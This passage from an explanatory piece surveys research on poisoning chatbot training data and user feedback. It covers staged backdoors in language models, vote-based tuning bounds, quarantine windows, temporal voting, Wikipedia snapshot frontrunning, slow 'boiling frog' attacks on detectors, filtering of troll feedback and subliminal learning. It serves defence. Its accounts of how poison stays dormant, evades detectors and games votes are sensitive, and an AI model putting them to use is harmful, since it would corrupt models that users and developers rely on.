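Spreading poisoned examples thinly doesn't weaken the attack either. In further tests, the researchers varied how densely they packed poisoned examples into the small groups that training works through. When the examples were packed densely, it took more of them to make the backdoor work. The researchers tentatively suggest that the backdoor requires a certain number of separate adjustments to the model, and twenty poisoned examples in one group produce only one. If so, a developer who shuffles a pool before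 training may help an attacker whose poisoned examples arrived close together.

Later training on clean data helps. The researchers gave another model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened but didn't vanish during the test. In an appendix, they report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They consider it unsettled whether such backdoors can survive that training, because their models were small, their assistant training was simpler than a real developer's, and earlier work on larger models had found backdoors that did survive.

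### Poison spread over successive stages

If clean training can suppress a backdoor, each new update might remove a backdoor planted in the last. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They trained models with up to 8 billion weights in two stages, first fine-tuning on example answers and then preference tuning. The attacker could poison either stage or both to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger phrase.

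The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of refusals. When the researchers poisoned 90 of them (2%), the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. They then ran the second stage on clean preference data, and compliance fell to almost zero, so anyone who tested the model at that point would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

The first-stage poison was dormant. The paper compares three attacks on the smallest model. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusals in the first stage alone had no effect after a clean second stage. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs in the second stage alone worked on 92.8% of requests, but poisoning 0.5% of the first stage and 1% of the second worked on 100%. The paper treats the last two attacks as using the same total amount of poison, 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the percentages refer to different datasets,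 and 0.5% of 4,500 refusals is only about 22 examples. A safer conclusion is that a very small amount of poison in the first stage made the second attack easier.

The effect was starker when the second stage used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences to score answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the first stage. On the larger models, doing both brought the backdoor back. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, in which a developer who checks each stage separately finds each attack harmless and misses their combined effect.

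The attacks reinforced each other when both used the same trigger, as a single attacker or a coordinated group would. When the researchers simulated two unrelated attackers using different triggers, each trigger had a separate effect, and the later attack was stronger. On Llama-3 8B, adding clean preference tuning between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model prevented the second attack from reviving the first.

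The stages in this study were different kinds of training, not successive rounds of user feedback, and the attacker needed access to the example answers as well as the preferences. Still, the result should worry a developer who starts each update from the previous checkpoint, because remnants of an old attack may stay in the weights and make the next one easier. Going back to an older, trusted checkpoint and training it on all the feedback collected since would avoid carrying those remnants forward, but it would take more computing power and would help only if the developer had removed the old poison from the feedback.

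### Limiting what each user can change

All these attacks rely on each training example pushing the weights in its own direction. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called BBoxER, in which feedback can only decide votes between versions of a model. BBoxER makes a small random change to a model and compares the result with the best version so far. If more of the collected preferences favour the changed model, it becomes the new best version, and the process repeats.

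The only feedback used in training is which version won, not the users' prompts or the model's answers. An attacker can therefore vote for one version over another, but can't teach either of them about wags.

This makes it possible to calculate how much influence a few hostile votes can have. The paper gives an upper limit on the probability that an attack changes the final model:

(2*m* + 1)*b* / √(2π*s*).

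Here *s* is the number of independent preferences that go into each comparison, *m* is the number of them that the attacker can alter in each comparison, and *b* is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 preferences, 10 of them altered, and a single comparison, the limit is

21 / √(62,832) ≈ 0.084,

or about 8%.

Ten altered votes can change the winner only if the honest count was within ten votes of a tie. There are 21 such counts, from ten below half to ten above, so the probability of a changed winner is at most 21 times the highest probability of any single count. For several comparisons, the proof adds up their risks.

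However, the proof mistakenly puts the highest probability of a single count at 1/√(2π*s*), which is half the correct value. Two voters who each toss a coin will split one to one half of the time, but the paper's formula gives a maximum of 28%. The corrected limit is twice as high, or about 17% in the example. The 8% figure still applies to the narrower case where honest users are evenly split and the attacker wants one particular version to win. The chance that ten altered votes decide the result is then 7.9%.

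The risk is highest when honest users are evenly split. If 52% of them prefer one version, the chance that ten altered votes overturn the result is below one in 10,000. Adding voters also reduces the risk, but slowly. With a hundred times as many voters, the risk from ten altered votes falls to a tenth. The hostile group from the opening example, with 300 votes in a million, would have about a 23% chance of deciding an evenly split vote in its favour and practically no chance of deciding a lopsided one.

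The number of comparisons is the weak point. Labiad and colleagues used 150 or more in their experiments, mostly on about 7,500 school maths problems, with correct answers in place of human votes. Under those conditions, even the uncorrected formula gives a limit of 208% for a single altered preference, which rules nothing out. To keep the risk from ten altered votes at 8.4% over 150 comparisons, a developer would need 225 million preferences for each comparison. After 150 comparisons, the share of problems solved had risen only from 77.3% to 77.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 80.0% to 82.9% for a smaller Qwen model.

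The formula is more useful for a single decision, such as which of two finished checkpoints to release. A developer could let users vote on that and know roughly how much ten hostile votes could affect the result. But the limit covers only the vote, so if both checkpoints have already learned to write insecure code from poisoned ratings, users will be choosing between two bad models. *m* also counts votes rather than people, so an attacker can raise it by voting from a thousand accounts.

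### What pooling is good for

Suppose that 200 accounts each praise one false answer about wags over a week. A developer with a live-learning model might notice the pattern on Friday, after the model had learned from most of the ratings. With a batched update, the ratings would still be in storage, and the developer could delete them before the model trained on them.

Pooling the feedback also makes coordinated ratings easier to spot. One thumbs-up for a claim about an unknown animal looks like a joke or a mistake, but 200 from accounts opened in the same week look like a campaign. A live system could keep the same records and run the same comparison, but each rating would have updated the model before later ones made it look suspicious.

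Batching also deprives attackers of immediate feedback. Tay's trolls could see within minutes that a trick worked and pass it on. Someone attacking a batched update has to wait for the next checkpoint to learn whether the ratings had any effect, and by then the developer may have changed the filters. In the meantime, an attacker can test the attack on an open model. Each of the MIT team's training runs took less than an hour on one high-end chip. But such a test doesn't show how the developer selects feedback, which may determine whether the attack succeeds.

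A bigger pool makes poisoned examples harder for reviewers to find. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 examples chosen at random. If the pool has 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the reviewer will see about ten of them and may well become suspicious. If the same 100 are among a million clean ones, the reviewer will most likely see none. The evidence so far suggests that the model may learn nearly as much from the poison in the larger pool, so a bigger pool is not safer in itself.

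Developers should therefore set their limits in numbers of examples, separately for each subject or claim. In a pool of a million ratings, a rule that raises an alarm only when suspicious ratings exceed 1% would let through 10,000 hostile ones, fifty times as many as the MIT team used to get insecure code into most of a model's answers.

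## Setting a quarantine window

If a developer trains a model at the end of each month, the time available to catch a hostile campaign depends on when the campaign starts. If 200 accounts start praising a false answer on the 2nd, the developer has four weeks to notice before training begins, but only a few hours if they start on the evening of the 30th. A quarantine window holds all feedback for the same period, say 14 days, before it may enter training, regardless of when it arrived.

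### What a delay can achieve

Developers learn of some campaigns without looking for them. Tay's trolls organised in public, so a developer who had held Tay's conversations back for a week would have known about the trolls before training on their messages. Other campaigns are exposed through the accounts they use. Suppose a bank reports that someone used a stolen card to pay for 50 subscriptions. The developer can ban the accounts and delete their ratings if the ratings are still in storage.

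A delay also lets the developer compare a burst of feedback with the activity before and after it. Suppose answers recommending one brand of painkiller usually get about 20 ratings a day, then get 400 in one day. That evening, the developer can't tell whether the cause was a coordinated campaign or a news story about the drug. A week later, it can check whether questions about the drug rose along with the ratings, as they would after a news story, and whether the accounts that left the ratings ever rated anything else.

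Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the developer has a 10% chance of discovering a campaign on any given day, the chance of missing it seven days running is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so a week's wait catches 52% of such campaigns. After 30 days the figure is 96%. With weaker checks, the same windows achieve much less:

| Daily chance of discovery | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
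|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 19% | 60% | 94% |
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table overstates the benefit of long windows because it assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection. In practice, if the checks have missed a campaign for two weeks, they may be unable to detect that kind of campaign. If the checks can't detect half of all campaigns, no window will catch more than half.

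The bottom row applies when the harm shows only once a model has trained on the feedback. Praise for insecure code, for instance, looks no more suspicious on the thirtieth day than on the first. The developer can check for such harm by training a trial copy on the feedback during the wait. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, training a filter with and without each new message and rejecting any message that makes the filter much worse. With a language model, a trial for every rating would take far too much computation, but a trial for each suspicious group of ratings might not.

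A long window can also let an attacker's ratings into training. If a campaign runs for 20 days before anyone discovers it and the window is 14 days, the first six days of ratings have already gone into training. Those six days could be enough for the attack to work, since a few hundred examples on an obscure subject may change a model.

### Measuring an attack in time

Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker can poison only a certain number of examples. This is a poor limit for user feedback, because the attacker can open more accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead and allow any number of poisoned examples. They assume that every example carries a timestamp the attacker can't forge. This assumption suits user feedback because the developer's servers record when each rating arrives, so a user can choose when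 to submit a rating but can't backdate it.

The paper defines earliness as how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration as how long it lasted, from the first poisoned example to the last. Both include the first and last periods, so if collection ends in December and the attacker was active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two.

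If a quarantine window keeps the latest two months of feedback out of training, an attack with an earliness of two months or less can't affect the model, even if it involves a million ratings. But this protection is temporary, because the poisoned ratings stay in storage and enter training two months later unless someone finds them first. Even if the attacker was active for only a single day, that day's ratings are just as harmful after two months in storage.

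### Letting models from different periods vote

Wang and Feizi propose a defence, temporal aggregation, that also works against poisoned data that goes undetected. The developer trains a separate model on each period's data, keeps the most recent models, and has them vote on every answer. Each update requires training only one new model, which replaces the oldest.

Suppose there are five models, each trained on one month of news headlines, and all five assign a new headline to "Travel". Poison confined to the last two months can change at most two votes, so "Travel" still wins by at least three to two. If the poison covers three months, the attacker may control three votes and win. For unanimous models, the answer is certain to survive as long as

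*k* − *τ* > *τ*,

where *k* is the number of models and *τ* the number of poisoned months. With *k* = 5, the condition holds for *τ* = 2, since 3 > 2, and fails for *τ* = 3, since 2 is less than 3. When the models disagree, the full version of the rule also counts the votes that a rival answer already has and allows for ties. The developer can check it for each headline just by looking at the votes. The certificate guarantees only that the poison didn't decide the answer, which may still be wrong.

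The same five models also withstand an attack on any two consecutive months, not just the last two. If each model instead trains on two months of data, so that neighbouring models share some of it, poison from two consecutive months in the middle can reach three models. The certificate then covers only attacks lasting one month.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017. The models had to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. Wang and Feizi simulated monthly updates by having models classify each month's headlines after training only on earlier months. They used the first 36 months only for training, which left 91,329 headlines for testing. They then calculated the robust fraction, the share of test headlines that the system classified correctly and would certainly still have classified correctly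 after any attack within a given time limit.

With 24 models, each trained on one month, the guarantee covered what Wang and Feizi call a "sizable share" of headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The first range is close to the limit for 24 votes, since even unanimous models can generally withstand only 11 poisoned months. The share of headlines covered should be judged against the modest 54.09% that a single model trained on the latest month classified correctly, with no attack and no voting. Wang and Feizi describe the loss of accuracy from voting as "minimal" but do not quantify it in their discussion.

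Voting also delays the response to genuine changes. Suppose the name of a holiday resort becomes the name of a war. If the older models all still vote for "Travel", headlines about the war will be labelled "Travel" until a majority of the models have trained on the news. With five monthly models that takes three months, and with 24 it takes 13. The delay has the same cause as the protection against short attacks, since no short run of data can decide the outcome.

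The voting method doesn't carry over directly to a chat model. Five classifiers choosing among 41 categories will often agree, but five chat models asked for a vegan pasta recipe will write five different recipes, so there is no majority to count. A developer could make the models vote on each word as they write, but every word would then need its own certificate, and one successful attack on an early word could change the rest of the answer.

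The models also have to be independent. If a chat developer starts each update from the previous checkpoint, the effects of poisoned January data carry over to the February and March models, so one bad month can affect several votes. Wang and Feizi avoided this by training only a small classifier each month on top of the same fixed language model. This also saved computation, because the language model had to process each headline only once. But the vote offers no protection if the shared language model is poisoned. In a chat product, the method works best for choosing from a short list of outputs, such as when a separate classifier decides whether a request is dangerous.

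### Predictable schedules

An attacker who knows when a developer collects data can tamper with the source just beforehand, leaving nobody time to react. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this frontrunning and studies it on Wikipedia, a common source of training text for language models. Developers usually download snapshots of Wikipedia instead of copying the live site, and at the time of the study these were produced on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a vandal's edit is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

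The program took nearly a day to work through the English Wikipedia, in a fixed order and at a steady pace. The researchers could therefore use the previous snapshot to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. The true times they used to check these predictions were also uncertain by about half an hour, so they assumed that an attacker could time an attack to within an hour.

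Carlini and colleagues next needed to know how long a malicious edit survives. Inserting some would have been unethical, so they measured how soon editors reversed existing edits they objected to, using data from January 2021 to June 2022. About half of these reversals came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour. Combining the two sets of timings, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates of up to 25.3%. Smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

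Nobody would reach 6.5% in practice, because Wikipedia blocks accounts and limits how fast they can edit, as the researchers acknowledge. But an attacker planting one false claim needs only a few articles and can try each several times.

The paper proposes two defences. In the first, Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Malicious edits lasted 2.5 hours on average, so if an attacker edited articles at arbitrary times, 89.5% of those articles would be copied without the malicious edit. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore edits that editors remove.

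The second defence is a quarantine window. Wikipedia would take the snapshot, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The corrections must come from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. The 90% figure is optimistic because the researchers could time only the edits that somebody eventually reversed, which leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed.

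Thousands of volunteers watch Wikipedia's public list of changes, so an edit can get a lot of scrutiny in a day. With chat feedback, nobody outside the company can see that an account has given a thumbs-up to a false answer. Ratings in a private database may get no scrutiny at all in that time, so the developer can't assume that the same wait will catch the same share of bad entries.

### The patient attacker

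A window makes a sudden burst easier to spot, so a patient attacker will avoid bursts. If the developer compares each week's feedback with the previous week's, the attacker can add a little more every week, and each week will look much like the last. Security researchers studied this kind of attack long before chatbots, using detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it.

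In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested attacks on a detector using traffic from Abilene, an American research network. The attacker wanted to flood part of the network undetected, so it first sent junk traffic for the detector to learn from. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After a week in which junk added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. In a slower attack, which the paper calls Boiling Frog, the attacker raised the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks, after which a flood had a 50% chance of getting through. The group later developed a defence for the same type of detector in *Antidote* (2009).

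*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far a patient attacker can get against a very simple detector. The detector represents each web request as a point, takes the average of its training points as the centre of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm for any point farther than a set distance, the radius, from that centre. The attacker sends requests that lie just inside the boundary. The detector accepts and learns from them, and the centre moves a little towards the planned attack.

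Suppose the detector has *n* training points and drops an old one whenever it learns a new one. Each hostile point then moves the centre by 1/*n* of the radius, so *i* hostile points move it by *i*/*n*. If the detector never forgets anything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the centre moves by at most

ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

With 1,000 training points, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 hostile points if the detector discards old data and about 19,000 if it keeps them. But the 20 kinds of real web attack that Kloft and Laskov tested lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 180 points if the detector discards old data and 197 if it doesn't, so keeping old data makes little difference when the attack already looks almost normal.

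These calculations assume that all the new data come from the attacker. If honest traffic keeps arriving too, it pulls the centre back, and the further the centre has moved, the harder it pulls. The average shift can then never exceed

*ν* / (1 − *ν*)

radii, where *ν* is the attacker's share of the new data. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.11 radii on average and no further, even after years. For the 20 kinds of attack, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%. In a simulation of one that should have needed 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

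This limit is the most encouraging result in the older literature for anyone designing a quarantine window, but it depends on honest data about the same subject. The detector has a single centre, and every honest request pulls on it. For a subject that only the attacker rates, such as wags, *ν* is 1 and the formula sets no limit. A language model is also far more complicated than an average of points. The result gives reason to expect that a patient attacker will achieve little on subjects that many honest users rate, but it offers no reassurance about other subjects.

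Some detectors learn only from data that raised no alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) points out that this rules out abrupt poisoning but still lets gradual changes through, and the paper's attacks on such a detector succeeded. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) also studied neural network detectors that learn online, but found those in industrial control harder to poison than learning systems in other fields.

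A developer can also measure the wrong thing during the wait, as research on spam filters shows. Nelson and colleagues assumed a filter that an organisation retrains periodically, such as every week. The attacker sends it emails full of ordinary English words. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter diverted so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it. Counting emails would have shown an increase of only 1%, but counting words would have revealed the attack at once. At about twice that number of emails, the attack contained roughly seven times as many words as all the other mail together.

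An attacker can also do damage with fewer words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports two tests in which researchers added common words to spam. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

To detect gradual change, the developer needs a fixed baseline. If it compares this week's ratings of painkiller answers with those from a reference period last year, 12 weekly increases of 5% compound to 80%, which is hard to overlook. Honest raters' opinions also change over a year, so such comparisons will raise more false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

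### Choosing the length

The window should be long enough for the developer's checks to produce a result. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for perhaps 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate reliably. If the rate is too high, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. For chat feedback, 24 hours will seldom be enough, because the slowest useful check may be a payment dispute or a human investigation. A developer with records of past campaigns can measure how long each one ran before anyone noticed, and choose a window that would have covered most of them.

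Every extra day also delays honest corrections. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dosage to 100 people a day until the next update, and the developer has a 10% chance each day of catching a campaign. Extending the window from 7 to 30 days raises the chance of catching the campaign from 52% to 96%, but another 2,300 people get the wrong dosage. Going from 30 to 60 days adds only four percentage points and affects another 3,000 people. Few developers will know these numbers so exactly, but the harm from waiting generally grows steadily while each further day adds less to the chance of catching a campaign.

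The effect of stale data also varies by subject. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest 12 months of headlines instead of the latest month alone, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 42% to 57% on college news. This is only indirect evidence about windows, because they added old data rather than delaying new data, but it suggests that a single window would be too long for some subjects and needlessly short for others. A developer could hold feedback on current events for days and feedback on writing style for months, and correct urgent errors, such as the dosage, by other means. A long hold also means training on answers from a checkpoint that may no longer be in service, which some training methods handle badly.

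Random collection times make a short campaign less likely to succeed. Suppose the developer waits until the end of the month, picks ten of its 30 days at random, and trains only on feedback from those days. A one-day burst then has a one-in-three chance of entering the training data. To be certain of getting feedback into the training data, an attacker has to continue for most of the month, which gives the developer more time to notice. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know when an industrial detector will retrain has to inject poisoned data repeatedly. Sampling ten days discards two-thirds of the honest feedback. The developer could instead use all the feedback and keep the cut-off date secret, but this gives no protection against an attacker who is prepared to rate answers every day.

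Some campaigns will outlast any window, so the developer should also be able to delete a source's feedback after training. This requires recording which account each rating came from, by name or random code, and which checkpoints used it. The developer can then delete a hostile group's ratings and retrain from the last checkpoint that used none of them. Wang and Feizi note that being able to reverse attacks soon after they succeed would complement a time-based defence. An attacker would then need months to prepare a change that might last only days.

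## Filtering and human review of feedback

Suppose a developer is holding a million chatbot ratings in quarantine, and 250 of them reward insecure code. In pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The developer can look for the bad ratings by checking who sent each one and what it rewards. Checking the senders takes less work, so it makes sense to do that first.

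### Checking the accounts

Much of the research on such checks concerns public leaderboards, where visitors see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Cheaters try to push one chatbot up the ranking. Their methods would also work on training feedback, where checks have to protect a chatbot's answers on every subject rather than a single ranking.

Verifying accounts stops one person from voting repeatedly and anonymously. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that if voters had to log in and verify themselves, cheating would take many people acting together. An attacker may also be able to buy verified accounts. If each cost a dollar, the price of 250 accounts would deter a casual attacker but not a company selling a painkiller. Verification also discourages some honest people from giving feedback. A heroin user may recognize that an answer about doses is dangerous but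 refuse to give a phone number to report it.

Removing duplicates stops a script that submits the same feedback thousands of times. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested duplicate detection against attackers who vote for their own model whenever it appears and otherwise cast filler votes. Detection worked when the filler vote was always the same, such as a tie, but an attacker could evade it by choosing filler votes at random. Attackers who submit written feedback can use a language model to reword each copy. Honest users also repeat each other, so if a hundred nurses report the same wrong dosage in nearly the same words, the developer should merge the reports but record how many there were.

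A cap limits how much any one account can contribute. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing it on ordinary users' activity, such as the median. If the median user gives four ratings a month and the cap is set there, an attacker needs 63 accounts to submit 250 ratings in a month. But the same cap would discard 26 of the 30 corrections a pharmacist submits each month, and she may be the best-informed user the developer has. A separate cap for each subject would discard fewer of her corrections if they cover many drugs, and would still hinder an attacker who targets only one.

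The next check looks for accounts acting together. *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests flagging voters whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects. Attackers can evade this check by casting some of their votes normally. In the vote-rigging study, doing so with about 20% of their votes cut the detector's accuracy to 20% and reduced their gain in the ranking by less than 15%. The check can also flag genuine complaints as a coordinated campaign. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a rare illness and members of a patients' forum notice, 200 people who have never rated anything else may complain in the same week.

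### Checking the content

Software can score each item of feedback for abuse, falsehood or oddity. Filtering on these scores removes crude trolling, but also some angry complaints that are correct. It works much less well on feedback designed to look normal. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preferences for an image generator. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean examples, the detectors flagged at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that flagging at random would have caught.

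The vote-rigging study also tried discarding votes that contradict a strong historical record, such as a win for a model that nearly always loses. Such a filter is a problem for a system that is supposed to learn, because if the weaker model has just improved, the filter will discard the first honest votes for it as suspected manipulation.

A developer can also give more weight to sources it trusts. If a known pharmacist's rating counts ten times as much as a newcomer's, an attacker needs ten new accounts to match one pharmacist. But the attacker can steal trusted accounts, or earn trust with months of honest ratings before submitting false ones. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy training examples from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this less. Weighting also favours early users. If few Welsh speakers have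 used the chatbot long enough to earn trust, its Welsh will improve slowly.

### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta has published the fullest account so far of learning in batches from a public that includes trolls. It opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, and the launch paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a plan to train the model "in successive large batches".

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways of separating helpful users from trolls. They simulated the users, so they knew which were which. Each user received about ten messages that paid workers had already labelled safe or unsafe. Helpers passed on the right labels, while ordinary trolls, who made up half of the users, gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and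 tested it on 1,000 with correct labels.

To find suspect labels, the researchers divided the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for each part. They could then remove every label that disagreed with its prediction, remove all the data from users with too many disagreements, or combine the two by removing the worst users entirely and only the suspect labels of the rest. The table gives the classifier's error rate after each method:

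| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combine the two | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. It found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not from trolls. When there were no trolls, these filters made the classifier slightly worse because they discarded honest labels.

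Gaslight trolls submit only messages that are unsafe in ways that are hard to spot, and label all of them safe. Each of the three filters did more harm than good against these trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind to contradict the trolls' labels.

The group also tried its approach on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Again, considering a user's other messages worked better than judging each message alone. But the test used one small sample and measured whether software could find bad messages, not bad ratings.

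*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the next model, BlenderBot 3x. By then Meta had over 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The team called a conversation adversarial if safety software flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, 26% of the conversations it analysed were adversarial. According to the paper, about 30% of users were adversarial.

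Many of these users still gave honest feedback. Paid workers rated as good 80.9% of the responses that users liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in other conversations. A developer who threw out all feedback from people who swear at the bot would lose a lot of useful information.

Xu and colleagues next trained a reward model to tell good responses from bad. Trained on 94,428 user ratings, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users who disagreed too often with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on paid workers' labels, about a quarter as many, gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%. The filter thus helped much less than using a smaller set of more careful labels, although the comparison favours the paid workers because the test counted their unanimous verdicts as the truth.

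The reward model and a safety classifier then labelled the bot's past responses, and training made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The team also discarded positive examples from users who had produced unsafe ones. After three rounds, paid workers in 213 harmless conversations rated 94.4% of the new model's responses good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The public rated far fewer responses, giving a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's responses, up from 2.12%, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

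This training did not by itself make the bot safer. In tests on a smaller version, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team raised the share above 99% by adding examples in which the bot declined to discuss a sensitive subject, but it also had to train the bot not to decline in harmless conversations. A model therefore still needs training on how to respond to trolls, even if a filter removes what they try to teach it.

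Researchers no longer need to run their own public chatbot, as BlenderBot 3x's did, to collect feedback. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from existing collections of chats and trained models on them. Commercial developers train much stronger models on their users' ratings, but have published far less about how they filter those ratings. Attacks have also changed. Many of BlenderBot's trolls typed abuse, which software can recognise, whereas the attacker Hillel and colleagues imagine submits feedback that follows the form's rules.

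### How much people can check

After the automatic checks, the developer can send a sample of the feedback to human reviewers. Suppose they read a random 1% of the million ratings, and have a 10% chance of recognising a poisoned one when they see it. Each of the 250 poisoned ratings then has a 0.1% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)²⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

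Reading the 10,000 ratings in the sample at a minute each takes one person 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

The developer can spend those hours better by choosing what the reviewers read. Imagine a detector as weak as those in *The Alignment Illusion*. It flags about 50,000 ratings, including 21 or 22 of the poisoned ones. If the reviewers read 10,000 of the flagged ratings, their chance of catching something rises to 35%. Now suppose the account checks single out 20,000 ratings from new accounts that all rate the same few subjects, and that 200 of the 250 poisoned ratings are among them. Reading half of these makes success almost certain:

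| How the developer picks 10,000 ratings | Poisoned ratings read, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.5 | 22% |
| From those flagged by a weak detector | 4.3 | 35% |
| From suspicious groups of accounts | 100 | over 99.9% |

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the work in a similar way to protect recommendation systems. Behavioural checks that need little computation pick out suspicious users, and a language model then examines the titles and descriptions of the items involved.

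The calculation assumes that reviewers have an independent 10% chance of spotting each poisoned rating they review. If all 250 look alike, a reviewer who misses the first will probably miss the others too. In the extreme case, there is a single 10% chance that the reviewers can recognise this kind of poison at all. A random sample then has a 9% chance of catching it, and targeting cannot raise this above 10%. The developer would gain more from giving the reviewers better tools, such as a program that tests code for security holes.

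Catching one poisoned rating still leaves the other 249. To find them, the reviewer must be able to look up the account that submitted the caught rating, what else that account rated, and which other accounts behaved the same way. It therefore helps to show reviewers whole groups of ratings.

### What a careful reviewer can't see

An attacker can manipulate feedback using only honest votes. In one version, which *Leaderboard Hacking* calls strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions that a favoured model answers well and then votes for the better answer. A painkiller company could do the same by asking only about conditions for which its product is the best choice. Each rating would be correct, but the training data would contain far too many cases in which that brand wins. A reviewer reading one rating at a time would find nothing wrong, though counting the questions by subject might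 reveal the pattern.

In other cases, a reviewer could read all the data together and still find nothing wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used what remained to train a student model, another copy of the same original model. The student tended to name the teacher's animal as its favourite, although those lists contained only numbers.

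Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to preferences for people. When the teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump, a student built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on number lists from an ordinary teacher. To test whether the trait could be detected in the numbers, they trained a simple program to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

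The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute this to differences in how models represent a preference internally, so the traces it leaves in one model's output have little influence on a different model. They also found the effect only with low-rank training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, likewise found that the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights.

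The effect also weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and use. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training, 12.9% with no instructions, and 8.9% before training. Some models show little effect in any case. Ministral 8B showed almost none in tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, and some animals became less popular after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored them.

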